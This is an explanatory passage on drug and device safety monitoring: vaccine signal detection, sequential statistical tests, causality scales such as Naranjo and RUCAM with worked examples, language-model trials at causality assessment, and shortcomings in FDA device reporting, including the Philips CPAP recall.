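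*Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* counts 54 cases of the disorder among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021. The first 15 patients were all women, but 31% of the 54 were men. Thirty-nine of the 54 had been vaccinated before the pause, when officials knew of six cases. Part of the difference comes from a wider definition that included clots outside the brain. Six reports were enough to show that the disorder existed, but they were a poor guide to how common it was or who was at risk. In December 2021, after Oliver (2021) had reported nine deaths to the advisers, they recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Janssen's.

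### Monitoring health records continuously

Analysts at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the CDC and several large health care organizations, use records of members' vaccinations and diagnoses, so their work does not depend on someone first suspecting a vaccine. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes these records as updated weekly. They show how many people were vaccinated and include illnesses that no doctor would think to report. Analysts can also use them to compare vaccinated people with people who did not get the vaccine, or with the same people at another time.

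Checking every week creates a statistical problem. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm gets a new opportunity to raise one at each look, so over a year the overall chance climbs well above 5%. Sequential monitoring solves this by setting a stricter threshold in advance for the whole series of looks. One common test compares the cases observed so far, c, with the number expected, E, whenever c is larger:

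score = c × ln(c / E) − (c − E)

Suppose the plan sets the threshold at 3.5. If analysts expect two cases and find six, the score is 6 × ln 3 − 4, or about 2.6, so they keep watching. Six cases would be significant in a single test, since the probability of finding six or more when two are expected is under 2%. A seventh case would raise the score to about 3.8 and trigger an investigation.

Unlike VAERS, which covered the whole country, the Datalink was too small to help with the Janssen vaccine. At the time of the pause, it covered about 113,000 Janssen doses and had recorded no cases. At the eventual rate of 3.83 per million doses, that many doses would produce an average of 0.43 cases, so there was about a 65% chance of seeing none even though the vaccine caused the disorder.

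The two kinds of system worked well together on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that mRNA vaccines can cause in young men. Individual reports in Israel and the United States first raised suspicion of a link, as *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* recounts. Analysts then compared the number of observed cases with the number expected, and rapid analyses of the Datalink and other health records supported the signal.

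Similar monitoring might have detected rofecoxib's cardiovascular risks years earlier. Patadia and colleagues searched records covering 30 million Europeans and found a relative risk of 4.5 for heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. But they did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and the relative risk later settled at about 2. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026), Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues used British records to compare patients' rofecoxib use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use some months earlier. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between people, and it showed a clear increase in risk within two years of launch.

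That result may be too favourable because rofecoxib use was growing, so patients were more likely to be taking the drug in the later period whether or not it harmed them. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of data and found an overall increase of only 18%. Both research teams also knew which drug and which event to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have had to test many new drugs for many events and investigate all the false alarms.

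## Judging whether a drug caused the event in a single report

The first six reports about the Janssen vaccine were unusually easy to judge because blood tests on five of the women found antibodies typical of one rare disorder. Few reports contain such specific evidence. Assessors usually have a short account of someone who fell ill after taking a drug, often while taking others, and must decide how likely it is that the drug caused the illness.

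### The evidence assessors weigh

The event has to begin after the patient took the drug, and the delay has to be plausible for that kind of harm. A severe allergic reaction can start within minutes, but a tumour that doctors find two days after the first dose was almost certainly there already.

Assessors then look at what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug, which is called dechallenge. Improvement is only weak evidence that the drug was the cause, since many illnesses clear up by themselves and doctors often start a treatment on the day the patient stops the drug. A lack of improvement can also be weak evidence that the drug wasn't the cause. A birth defect doesn't go away whatever caused it, and nobody can withdraw a vaccine after injecting it.

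Rechallenge means giving the drug again. If the event returns (a positive rechallenge), coincidence is a much less likely explanation. But repeating a drug that may have damaged someone's liver is dangerous, so this evidence is rare. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of 1,484,350 FDA cases from 2024, or 0.4%.

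Assessors also look for other explanations, such as an infection, a second drug or the disease that the drug was meant to treat. According to LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health, no test can prove that a drug injured a liver, so doctors diagnose these injuries by ruling out other causes.

Finally, assessors consider whether the drug is known to cause the event, or plausibly could, given how it acts in the body. This helps them recognize familiar reactions, but it makes them less likely to attribute a new reaction to the drug, and new reactions are the ones regulators most need to find.

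### The WHO-UMC categories

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) have a system in which the assessor decides how to weigh all the evidence and picks one of six categories.

| Category | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Certain | As for "probable", but with stronger proof, normally a positive rechallenge |
| Probable or likely | The timing fits, the event eased when the patient stopped the drug, and another cause is unlikely |
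| Possible | The timing fits, but another drug or disease could also explain the event, or information is missing |
| Unlikely | The timing is wrong, or another cause explains the event better |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor is waiting for more information |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The report is too thin or contradictory to judge, and nobody can add to it |

The system has no points or fixed time limits. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes its guidelines as deliberately inexplicit. The system is meant for single reports. For a series of reports about the same event, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses different criteria, which the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, according to the centre's *Clinical assessment*.

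Suppose a 48-year-old woman who drinks no alcohol starts taking tablets for a fungal infection. The label lists liver injury as a side effect. Three weeks later her skin turns yellow, and a blood test shows 640 units per litre of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells. The upper limit of normal is 40. She stops the tablets, and her ALT falls to 360 after eight days and 100 after four weeks. A full set of tests finds no virus, gallstones or other disease.

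Her case is "probable" under the WHO-UMC system. The timing fits, she recovered after stopping the drug, and her doctors found no other cause, but nobody gave her the drug again. Suppose she had also been taking an antibiotic known to injure the liver, starting and stopping it on the same days as the tablets. Either drug could explain the injury, so the rating for the tablets drops to "possible".

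### Scoring the patient on the Naranjo scale

Many assessors prefer fixed questions with points. The best-known set, from *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), has ten questions, and "don't know" always scores 0. The last two columns show the scores for the tablets, first when the woman took nothing else and then when she also took the antibiotic.

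| Question | Yes | No | Tablets alone | With antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
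| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the patient's blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
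| 10. Does objective evidence, such as a blood test, confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **4** |
| **Category** | | | **Probable** | **Possible** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The scale therefore agrees with the WHO-UMC judgment in both versions of the case.

Small choices can change the score, however. If the doctors had never tested for other causes, such as hepatitis, question 5 would score 0 and the total would be 5, which is still "probable". LiverTox's instructions also allow a "yes" to question 4 without rechallenge if the reaction is well known and repeating the drug would be unethical. An assessor who applied that rule here would add 2 points and call the case "definite" without any new evidence about the patient.

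### A scale for one organ

The Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), named after the French drug company where it began, covers only liver injury, so it can be more exact about timing and which other diseases doctors must rule out. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* (Danan and Teschke, 2015) sets out the current version, which has seven items.

| Item | Range of points | Tablets alone | With antibiotic |
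|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time to onset: 5 to 90 days after the first dose earns the most | +1 to +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2. Fall in ALT after stopping | −2 to +3 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Risk factors: heavier drinking, age 55 or over | 0 to +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Other drugs or herbs | −3 to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 5. Tests for other causes | −3 to +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 6. Earlier evidence that the drug harms the liver | 0 to +2 | +2 | +2 |
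| 7. Accidental re-exposure | −2 to +3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **6** |

On this scale, a score of 9 or more means "highly probable", 6 to 8 "probable", 3 to 5 "possible", 1 or 2 "unlikely", and 0 or less "excluded". These thresholds apply to injuries that mainly damage liver cells, as in this case. A second version, for injuries that block the flow of bile, allows 180 days for recovery because such injuries heal more slowly.

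With the antibiotic in the case, the tablets are still rated "probable" on RUCAM but only "possible" on Naranjo. If the antibiotic's label listed liver injury, it would also score 6 on RUCAM, and both drugs would be rated the "probable" cause of the same injury. The Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a group of American liver specialists, avoids this by having three experts estimate the probability that each drug caused the injury. In its system, "probable" means a 50% to 75% chance, and only one drug in a case can be rated "probable" or higher.

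### How often assessors agree

To test their scale, Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 published cases, at first using only ordinary definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Any two of them chose the same category in 41% to 57% of cases. Some of these matches would occur by chance, so researchers correct for them with a statistic called kappa:

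kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two assessors who agreed least matched on 41% of cases and would have matched on about 25% by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and theirs was (0.41 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.21.

Six weeks later the same people scored the same cases with the new scale, and agreement (kappa) rose from 0.21–0.37 to 0.69–0.86. This is a big improvement, but the cases came from leading medical journals, which print much fuller accounts than regulators usually receive. Agreement also doesn't show that the answers were right. The study checked them against the judgment of three experts who had all helped write the paper.

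Other researchers have found less agreement between assessors using the scale. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) had seven assessors apply it to suspected reactions in children admitted to hospital, and kappa was only about 0.45. They then designed a flowchart to replace it, the Liverpool tool, and kappa was 0.60 on a new set of cases. But when Mouton and colleagues tried the Liverpool tool on patients in South Africa, kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system.

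| Study | Cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 63 from journals | Ordinary definitions | 0.21–0.37 |
| | | Naranjo | 0.69–0.86 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 40 children, then 40 more | Naranjo | 0.45, then 0.44 |
| | | Liverpool | 0.48, then 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 48 adults | Liverpool | 0.27 |
| | | WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
| Spanish study cited by LiverTox | 225 liver injuries | Naranjo | 0.17 |
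| | | RUCAM | 0.71 |

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because kappa depends on the mix of cases. Even the comparison within the South African study wasn't quite fair, because its four assessors were used to making overall judgments and had only just learned the flowchart. Still, both general-purpose scales did best when their designers used them, so a regulator should test a scale with its own staff and reports before relying on it.

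Different methods also disagree, mostly about cases in which a drug may have caused the event. *Hospitalizations Due to Adverse Drug Events in the Elderly* compared a research team's ratings of 290 hospital admissions with ratings from a modified Naranjo scale. Both methods rated 217 admissions "doubtful". In the other 73, at least one method rated a drug as at least a possible cause, but both rated it "probable" in only six. Overall agreement looks high in such a study because most cases are easy to dismiss.

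### The case against scales, and the reply

Gallagher and colleagues point out that nobody has justified the number of points for each Naranjo question or the thresholds between categories. A total of 7 does not correspond to any particular probability. RUCAM has the same problem. The invented patient's ALT was 360 on the eighth day, slightly too high for the full 3 points for a fast recovery. If it had been 330, her total would have been 9 instead of 8, making the case "highly probable", even though such a small difference in one blood test is almost no evidence of what injured her liver.

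Missing information distorts scores too. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Since "unknown" scores 0, even an obvious reaction may not reach "definite". Gallagher and colleagues describe children who had repeated fevers with low white blood cell counts during cancer chemotherapy. All the assessors considered the drugs definitely responsible, but the reactions did not score as "definite" on the scale.

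The Naranjo scale is also poorly suited to overdoses. Naranjo and colleagues excluded both accidental and deliberate poisoning from their definition of an adverse reaction. For an overdose, the useful facts are how much the patient took and when. The scale covers neither, although it gives one point for a toxic blood level.

Interactions between drugs are even harder to judge. A patient might take a heart drug safely for years, then start an antibiotic that stops the body from breaking it down, so that the heart drug builds up to a dangerous level. Neither drug would have caused harm alone. An assessor who scores them separately may blame the heart drug, because its level is toxic and earlier reports link it to the same reaction, and miss the combination. Naranjo and colleagues advised assessing interacting drugs together, but their ten questions are written for one drug.

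RUCAM works particularly poorly for patients taking many drugs and for new drugs. *Challenges and Future of Drug-Induced Liver Injury Research* notes that each suspect drug lowers the scores of the others, while drugs with a known record of liver injury get extra points. A revised, computerized version called RECAM drops the risk factors, which lack good evidence, and simplifies the scoring of timing. *Common Causes of Drug-Induced Liver Injury in 2025* describes RECAM as more objective than RUCAM but still calls for a more accurate tool. *A pharmacist-led framework for antibiotic-associated liver injury* favors RUCAM because researchers had applied it to 81,856 published drug cases by mid-2020. Such wide use shows that RUCAM is practical, but it is weak evidence that RUCAM is accurate.

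The best defence of scales is that they record the reasons for a judgment. If one doctor writes "probable" and another writes "possible", nobody can tell why they differ. In the 1981 study, most disagreement on the Naranjo scale came from question 5, on other causes, which pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer with "don't know". Mouton and colleagues traced disagreement over the Liverpool tool to two questions. One asked how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event. The other asked for objective evidence of how the drug caused the harm, and seven of the nine "yes" answers came from the same pharmacist.

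Itemized scores also let readers catch mistakes that a verdict alone would hide. *Acute liver injury linked to an adulterated weight-loss product*, a 2026 case report, gives a RUCAM total of 9, or "highly probable". Its table includes +1 because the patient had taken no other drugs that harm the liver, but the updated RUCAM allows at most 0 for that item. The correct total is 8, which is only "probable".

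This defence works only if the agency keeps the answers to the individual questions, not just the final category, and treats disagreement as useful information. If two assessors disagree about question 5, they know what to ask the patient's doctor next.

### Calculating a probability directly

Bayesian assessment replaces points with actual frequencies. It starts from how often the drug causes the event and how often the event happens anyway, then adjusts the odds for each finding in the report:

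odds that the drug caused it = (rate caused by the drug / rate from other causes) × likelihood ratio of each finding

A finding's likelihood ratio is how common the finding is in cases the drug caused, divided by how common it is in other cases. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent or each ratio already allows for the findings before it.

Suppose that in every 100,000 users, a drug causes four liver injuries a month and other causes produce one. Before anyone examines a patient with a liver injury, the odds that the drug caused it are 4 to 1, or 80%. If negative virus tests are twice as common in drug injuries as in other liver injuries, a negative result raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if the drug causes only half an injury a month per 100,000 users, the odds for the same patient with the same test results are even, or 50%.

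If a drug raises the risk of heart attacks by half, as in the earlier rofecoxib example, the starting odds that it caused any one user's heart attack are 1 to 2, or about a one in three chance.

Unlike a Naranjo score, the result of a Bayesian assessment is a probability, and anyone can see which assumptions produced it. The rates it needs are hard to get, especially for a new drug, whose effects the regulator is still trying to discover. LiverTox describes Bayesian assessment as not yet fully developed and too complicated for clinical practice.

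### Language models as assessors

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can make these judgments. Ha and colleagues gave four models from OpenAI and Google 337 drug-event pairs from FDA reports and asked them to assign each pair a WHO-UMC category. They compared the answers with the majority view of three experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.76 among the experts themselves. The experts had practised together first because they disagreed too much in an initial trial.

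The real gap may be somewhat wider than these figures show, since a majority view smooths out individual experts' mistakes and so should be easier to match. In one setup the model chose the experts' category 80% of the time, but always answering "unlikely" would have scored 61%. The models also received tidy summaries of drugs and dates, not the narratives that reporters write. However, the Gemini models dated from June 2025, and newer ones may do better.

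*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller models trained on medical text. The best one matched the experts' Naranjo category in about 63% of 150 reports, but matched their total score in only 36 (24%). It did best on questions that reports rarely address, such as whether the patient had received a placebo, and worse on questions about timing and other possible causes. The models also tended to give confident answers where the experts had written "unknown".

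The same model's agreement fell to 23% with a second method, which the study calls WHO-UMC. That comparison is hard to interpret because the steps the study describes come from a WHO procedure for vaccines, while 140 of the 150 reports came from the FDA's drug database. The two human experts agreed on every question in every report. The other agreement studies found nothing close to that, so the experts' answers may be a less reliable standard than they seem.

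Ha and colleagues suggest using models to sort reports first, with experts carefully reviewing the cases that a model calls "possible". But their best model was weakest in that category. When experts had called a pair "possible", 28% of the model's judgments were "possible", 32% were "probable" and 41% were "unlikely". Experts who reviewed only the cases that the model called "possible" would therefore miss most of the uncertain ones.

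## The FDA's medical device reports and the problem of unanalyzed filings

Someone has to read a report closely to judge what caused an event, and the FDA has long had too few people with time to do this for medical devices. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official whose company, Device Events, sells software for searching the reports, told MedTech Dive that the agency was receiving about 150,000 a month by 2021. Many were of little use because hospitals and manufacturers filed them late, left out essential details or labelled a death as a malfunction. The FDA has also left reports unread for months and kept millions of others out of its public database.

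### Who must report, and by when

The rules set different duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and surgical centres. The main sources for the table are *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), by the Institute of Medicine.

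| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Importers | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facilities | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device | No duty | 10 working days |

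A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury to the FDA if its device may have caused or contributed to it. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt this time. Many malfunction reports therefore describe near misses, which device makers must report but American pilots can report to NASA voluntarily. If an infusion pump stops and a nurse restarts it in time, the manufacturer has to predict whether another such failure would be likely to kill or seriously injure a patient.

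The five-day deadline applies when someone has to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The 30-day period starts when any employee learns of the event, but the five-day period starts only when an employee with supervisory or reporting duties learns that the event calls for such action.

Doctors' offices don't have to report, although they increasingly use high-risk devices. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily, but the FDA relies almost entirely on manufacturers, which file more than 95% of reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

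For about three decades the reports went into the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database, which the public could search in redacted form. The FDA scheduled AEMS, the new database for all products, to replace MAUDE in May 2026, and a guide that MedDeviceGuide published that June describes AEMS as the successor. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the move changed some of the codes in the reports but did not change anyone's duty to file them.

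### Events that nobody reports

In 1986 the GAO found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach the agency. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals and other facilities to report problems, as manufacturers already had to.

GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compared death reports from manufacturers with those from facilities to see whether the new law was working. It found about 5,000 deaths between fiscal years 1992 and 1995 that manufacturers had reported and facilities had not. The law may not have required facilities to report all of them, but the comparison also missed any deaths that neither party reported.

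MedSun, a voluntary network, got a much larger share of its facilities to report. The FDA trained staff at 350 hospitals, nursing homes and clinics to recognize device problems and report them electronically. According to the Institute of Medicine, 252 of the 350 facilities sent in reports in 2007, compared with 267 of the thousands outside the network. The outside facilities had the same legal duty to report, but those that joined MedSun were probably more willing to do so in the first place, so training doesn't explain the whole difference.

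Manufacturers also keep reports to themselves. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported adverse events to the maker of Essure, a permanent birth control implant. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA received 1,023 reports over the same period, about one for every 31 complaints. Some complaints may not have met the reporting threshold, but the company decided which ones did.

### Late reports

In 2025 Alexander Everhart of Washington University and his colleagues measured how quickly manufacturers report events. For all 4,432,548 initial reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the company said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The counts in the table come from *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release from BMJ Group, the study's publisher.

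| Type of event | Reports | Received more than 30 days after the company learned of the event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| **All** | **4,432,548** | **600,497** | **13.5%** |

These shares are probably too low, because another 685,094 reports had missing or impossible dates, such as an FDA receipt date earlier than the date the company learned of the event. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. The press release's figure of "over 1.2 million" late reports includes every report without a usable date, though many of those may have arrived on time.

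Two thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the company learned of the event. Late reports also made up a larger share of dated reports for the highest-risk class of devices (22.4%) than for the lowest (6.9%).

Three companies filed 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (BD) with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1%. A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records after a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints. If so, BD's system had failed to recognize roughly 150,000 cases, and the company had not deliberately withheld them. Either way, a regulator looking for a faulty pump would have received the reports late.

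Late filing is harder to excuse in the case of one glucose monitor, which accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its maker sent on-time reports steadily throughout the period but filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. An analyst watching the monthly count would have seen nothing unusual until the recall, when a warning was no longer useful.

Everhart's team could not tell why companies filed late or whether the delays harmed patients. It also could not check the five-day rule, because the database doesn't show which reports fall under it. Most manufacturers filed on time, so the 30-day deadline is evidently feasible.

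### Deaths filed under another heading

Whoever files a device report labels it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The rules call for the death label if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or if nobody knows the cause. The label matters because the FDA reads every death report by hand but lacks the staff to do this for most others, according to ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*.

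Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration*, searched the narratives for deaths under the wrong label. Their software looked through MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired", and found 290,141 reports that suggested a death or serious injury. Of these, 151,145 carried the death label. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 from the other 138,996 and found that in 23% the patient had died. Applied to the whole group, that share gives about 31,552 deaths under other labels:

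share of deaths mislabelled = 31,552 / (31,552 + 151,145) ≈ 17%

News coverage confused the two percentages. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, wrote that 23% of the reports about patients who died were filed in a category other than death. The correct figure is 17%.

The FDA objected that the word "death" in a narrative doesn't always make the event a reportable death. Many of the reports concerned high-risk devices in very sick patients, who may have died of their illness. The largest group, 13.3% of the reports the software found, involved pumps that help a failing heart. The objection is fair, because the study counted deaths mentioned in narratives and did not establish that each one broke the rule. But the rule requires the death label whenever the cause is unknown, which must often be the case for patients with advanced heart failure. The software would also have missed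 deaths described in words that were not among its search terms.

Kinard co-wrote the study, which used her company's software, so she had a commercial interest in showing that such searches find something. However, the method is simple enough for the FDA to repeat. The mislabelling is the filers' mistake, but the agency could have caught much of it by searching the text for "patient expired".

### Missing details and missing devices

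Even a report that is on time and correctly labeled may not be informative. A 2009 audit by the health department's inspector general, cited by the Institute of Medicine, found that half of the roughly 141,000 reports from manufacturers in 2007 lacked information identifying the device, such as a model number, and 11% did not describe what had happened. Without a model number, an analyst can't tell whether ten failures involve one faulty product or ten different ones.

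Follow-up often fails as well. The patient may be suing, the doctor and the hospital may fear a lawsuit, and nobody pays them to answer questions. Sometimes the device is no longer available to examine. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a study of FDA databases, counted 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019, and the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of them.

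A unique device identifier, a code that shows exactly which model a patient received, would solve part of the problem. It can be missing from a public report because the filer left the field empty or because the FDA redacted it. The founder of Device Events has asked for every report to include the identifier and for the FDA to stop redacting it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

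Device reports, like drug reports, can't be used to calculate rates of adverse events, because for most devices nobody has reliable figures on how many are in use.

### Summary reports and the hidden database

Some reports were missing from MAUDE because the FDA had agreed to accept them in another form. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in the late 1990s, a manufacturer could get permission to send periodic coded lists of well-known injuries and malfunctions instead of a full report on each. The FDA kept the lists in an internal database.

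Summarizing reports of familiar faults was a reasonable idea, because the five-hundredth account of the same fault adds little and reading it takes time from new problems. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine noted that the summaries let analysts follow trends, but thought they might no longer be useful because they contained so little new information.

The secrecy was much harder to defend, because a surgeon who searched MAUDE for a device saw only the individual reports and could not tell how many more existed elsewhere. For surgical staplers, the hidden reports far outnumbered the public ones. After Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the programme in 2019, the FDA closed it and published the millions of old reports.

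By then some of these reports had a replacement. POGO's *IG Calls for Detailed Reporting on Medical Device Failures* recounts that a 2017 law loosened the rules on reporting malfunctions. Since 2018, makers of many devices have been able to combine similar malfunctions into one quarterly report. These summaries are public, and companies must still report deaths and serious injuries individually.

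The new format can mislead anyone who counts reports, though. Suppose a device has 100 injuries and 900 malfunctions in a year. With individual reports, injuries make up 10% of its entries in the database. If the company condenses the 900 malfunctions into 9 summaries, injuries make up 92%, and a disproportionality analysis would suggest an alarming change even though the device works as it did before. Each summary gives the number of events it covers, so an analyst can correct for this by counting events instead of entries.

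Registries raise a similar problem. Researchers quoted by MassDevice say the summaries that a registry of heart valve procedures sends to the FDA may leave out or obscure important data.

### Whether anyone reads the reports

A contractor enters each report in the database, and then a safety analyst, generally a nurse or an engineer, looks for signs of a serious risk. Analysts can ask the reporter for missing details, consult colleagues and decide at internal meetings whether to investigate further. They are supposed to prioritize the five-day reports and "Code Blue" reports, which cover events such as child deaths, explosions, fires and electrocutions.

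The number of reports has grown far beyond what this procedure was built to handle. The FDA received 72,866 in 2003 and 150,210 in 2007. Kinard estimates that it received 65,000 a month in 2014 and 150,000 a month in 2021, or about 780,000 and 1.8 million a year. Spending five minutes on each of 1.8 million reports would take 150,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 80 people. In 1996 the whole device reporting programme had about 80 full-time posts, which also covered computer support, follow-up and inspections. Kinard says staffing has not kept up with the number of reports since then.

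Auditors have found backlogs for decades. In the 1990s the FDA gave priority to reports of deaths and serious injuries, and almost 50,000 malfunction reports waited nearly two years for processing and review. The GAO regarded malfunction reports as essential because they can reveal a dangerous fault before it kills anyone. Reviewing deaths and serious injuries first makes sense if some reports have to wait, but during a two-year delay a reported fault can kill someone before the FDA reviews it.

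The inspector general's 2009 audit, which covered 2003 to 2007, found that the FDA assigned only 10% of malfunction reports to an analyst, as Shapiro (2010) notes in *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform*. Analysts read fewer than a third of their assigned reports within 30 days and fewer than half within 60.

Manufacturers filed 54 five-day reports in 2007, about one a week, and analysts read 6% of them, or roughly three, within five days of receipt. In the four previous years the share was below 1%. There were too few reports for volume to explain why so many weren't read on time, since even a badly understaffed office could have read one urgent report a week if someone had set it aside on arrival.

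Filers were also at fault. Manufacturers sent 31% of the five-day reports late in 2007, and facilities were late with 39% of their death and injury reports to the FDA. The agency rarely acted on this. HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009) reports that analysts told the auditors they usually raised lateness only when it was pervasive, and then with an informal phone call.

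The inspector general concluded that the FDA did not use the reports systematically to detect and address safety problems. That conclusion rests partly on missing records. Analysts documented little of their work, and the agency couldn't link its inspections to the reports that might have prompted them. The FDA may therefore have acted on more reports than the auditors could trace. The GAO had made the same complaint about undocumented follow-up 12 years earlier.

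Shapiro, a lawyer who writes for a blog on FDA regulation, argues that the FDA should abolish malfunction reports because they are the largest group, companies spend heavily on them, and nobody can show that they have prevented harm. With fewer reports, analysts might read all the ones about deaths and injuries. This last point is persuasive, but if analysts never saw 90% of the malfunction reports, the lack of results is weak evidence that those reports couldn't have prevented harm. The FDA could test their value more cheaply by having analysts read a random sample and count the problems they find.

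Sources disagree about how many device reports the FDA now reads. Lalani and colleagues write that reports labeled as deaths are the only category in which it routinely reviews every report. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency reviews all device reports, whatever their label. Both statements could be true if "review" includes a brief screening. The FDA receives 150,000 reports a month, so most can hardly get more than that.

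### The Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics made ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeping person's airway open. The company fitted the machines with foam to make them quieter, but the foam could break down and release particles and chemicals into the air the patient breathed.

Philips knew of the problem as early as 2010, according to press investigations that two US senators cited in a letter to the GAO. The letter, which the trade magazine 24x7 quotes, also describes an internal evaluation in which the company found that inhaling the chemicals could cause "permanent impairment". Customers reported respiratory illnesses, kidney and liver conditions, and cancer. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips had received thousands of complaints that it did not pass on to the FDA before the recall.

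Philips recalled more than 15 million machines in 2021. The company maintains that it acted once it understood the significance of the foam problem, early that year. But the reporting rules don't allow a manufacturer to wait until it is sure. It must report when a device may have contributed to a serious injury, or when a malfunction would be likely to cause one if it recurred.

The FDA had reportedly received at least 30 reports about crumbling foam well before the recall, according to the senators' letter, which the Office of Senator Durbin published. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA faces federal probe over medical device oversight* mentions hundreds of earlier complaints about the machines, none of which led the agency to alert patients or doctors. The letter also cites reporting that the FDA knew Philips had withheld reports in the past and took no suitable action.

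Thirty reports are easy to overlook in a database that gains more than a million a year, especially if they arrive over a long period and most describe a malfunction. But these described the same unusual fault, foam coming apart inside a breathing machine, so an analyst who read even a few of them together would have had good reason to ask Philips what it knew. As with the Janssen vaccine, a few distinctive reports could have been enough to start an inquiry, and Philips already had thousands more.

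Reports rose sharply after the recall. By the time the CPAP machine left the market in 2024, the FDA had received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with it since 2021. These reports don't show that the foam caused the deaths, because users of such machines are often in poor health, and the recall, press coverage and lawsuits gave families a reason to report deaths they would otherwise have attributed to illness. Investigators also lacked a reliable count from before the publicity for comparison, because Philips had passed on so little information earlier.

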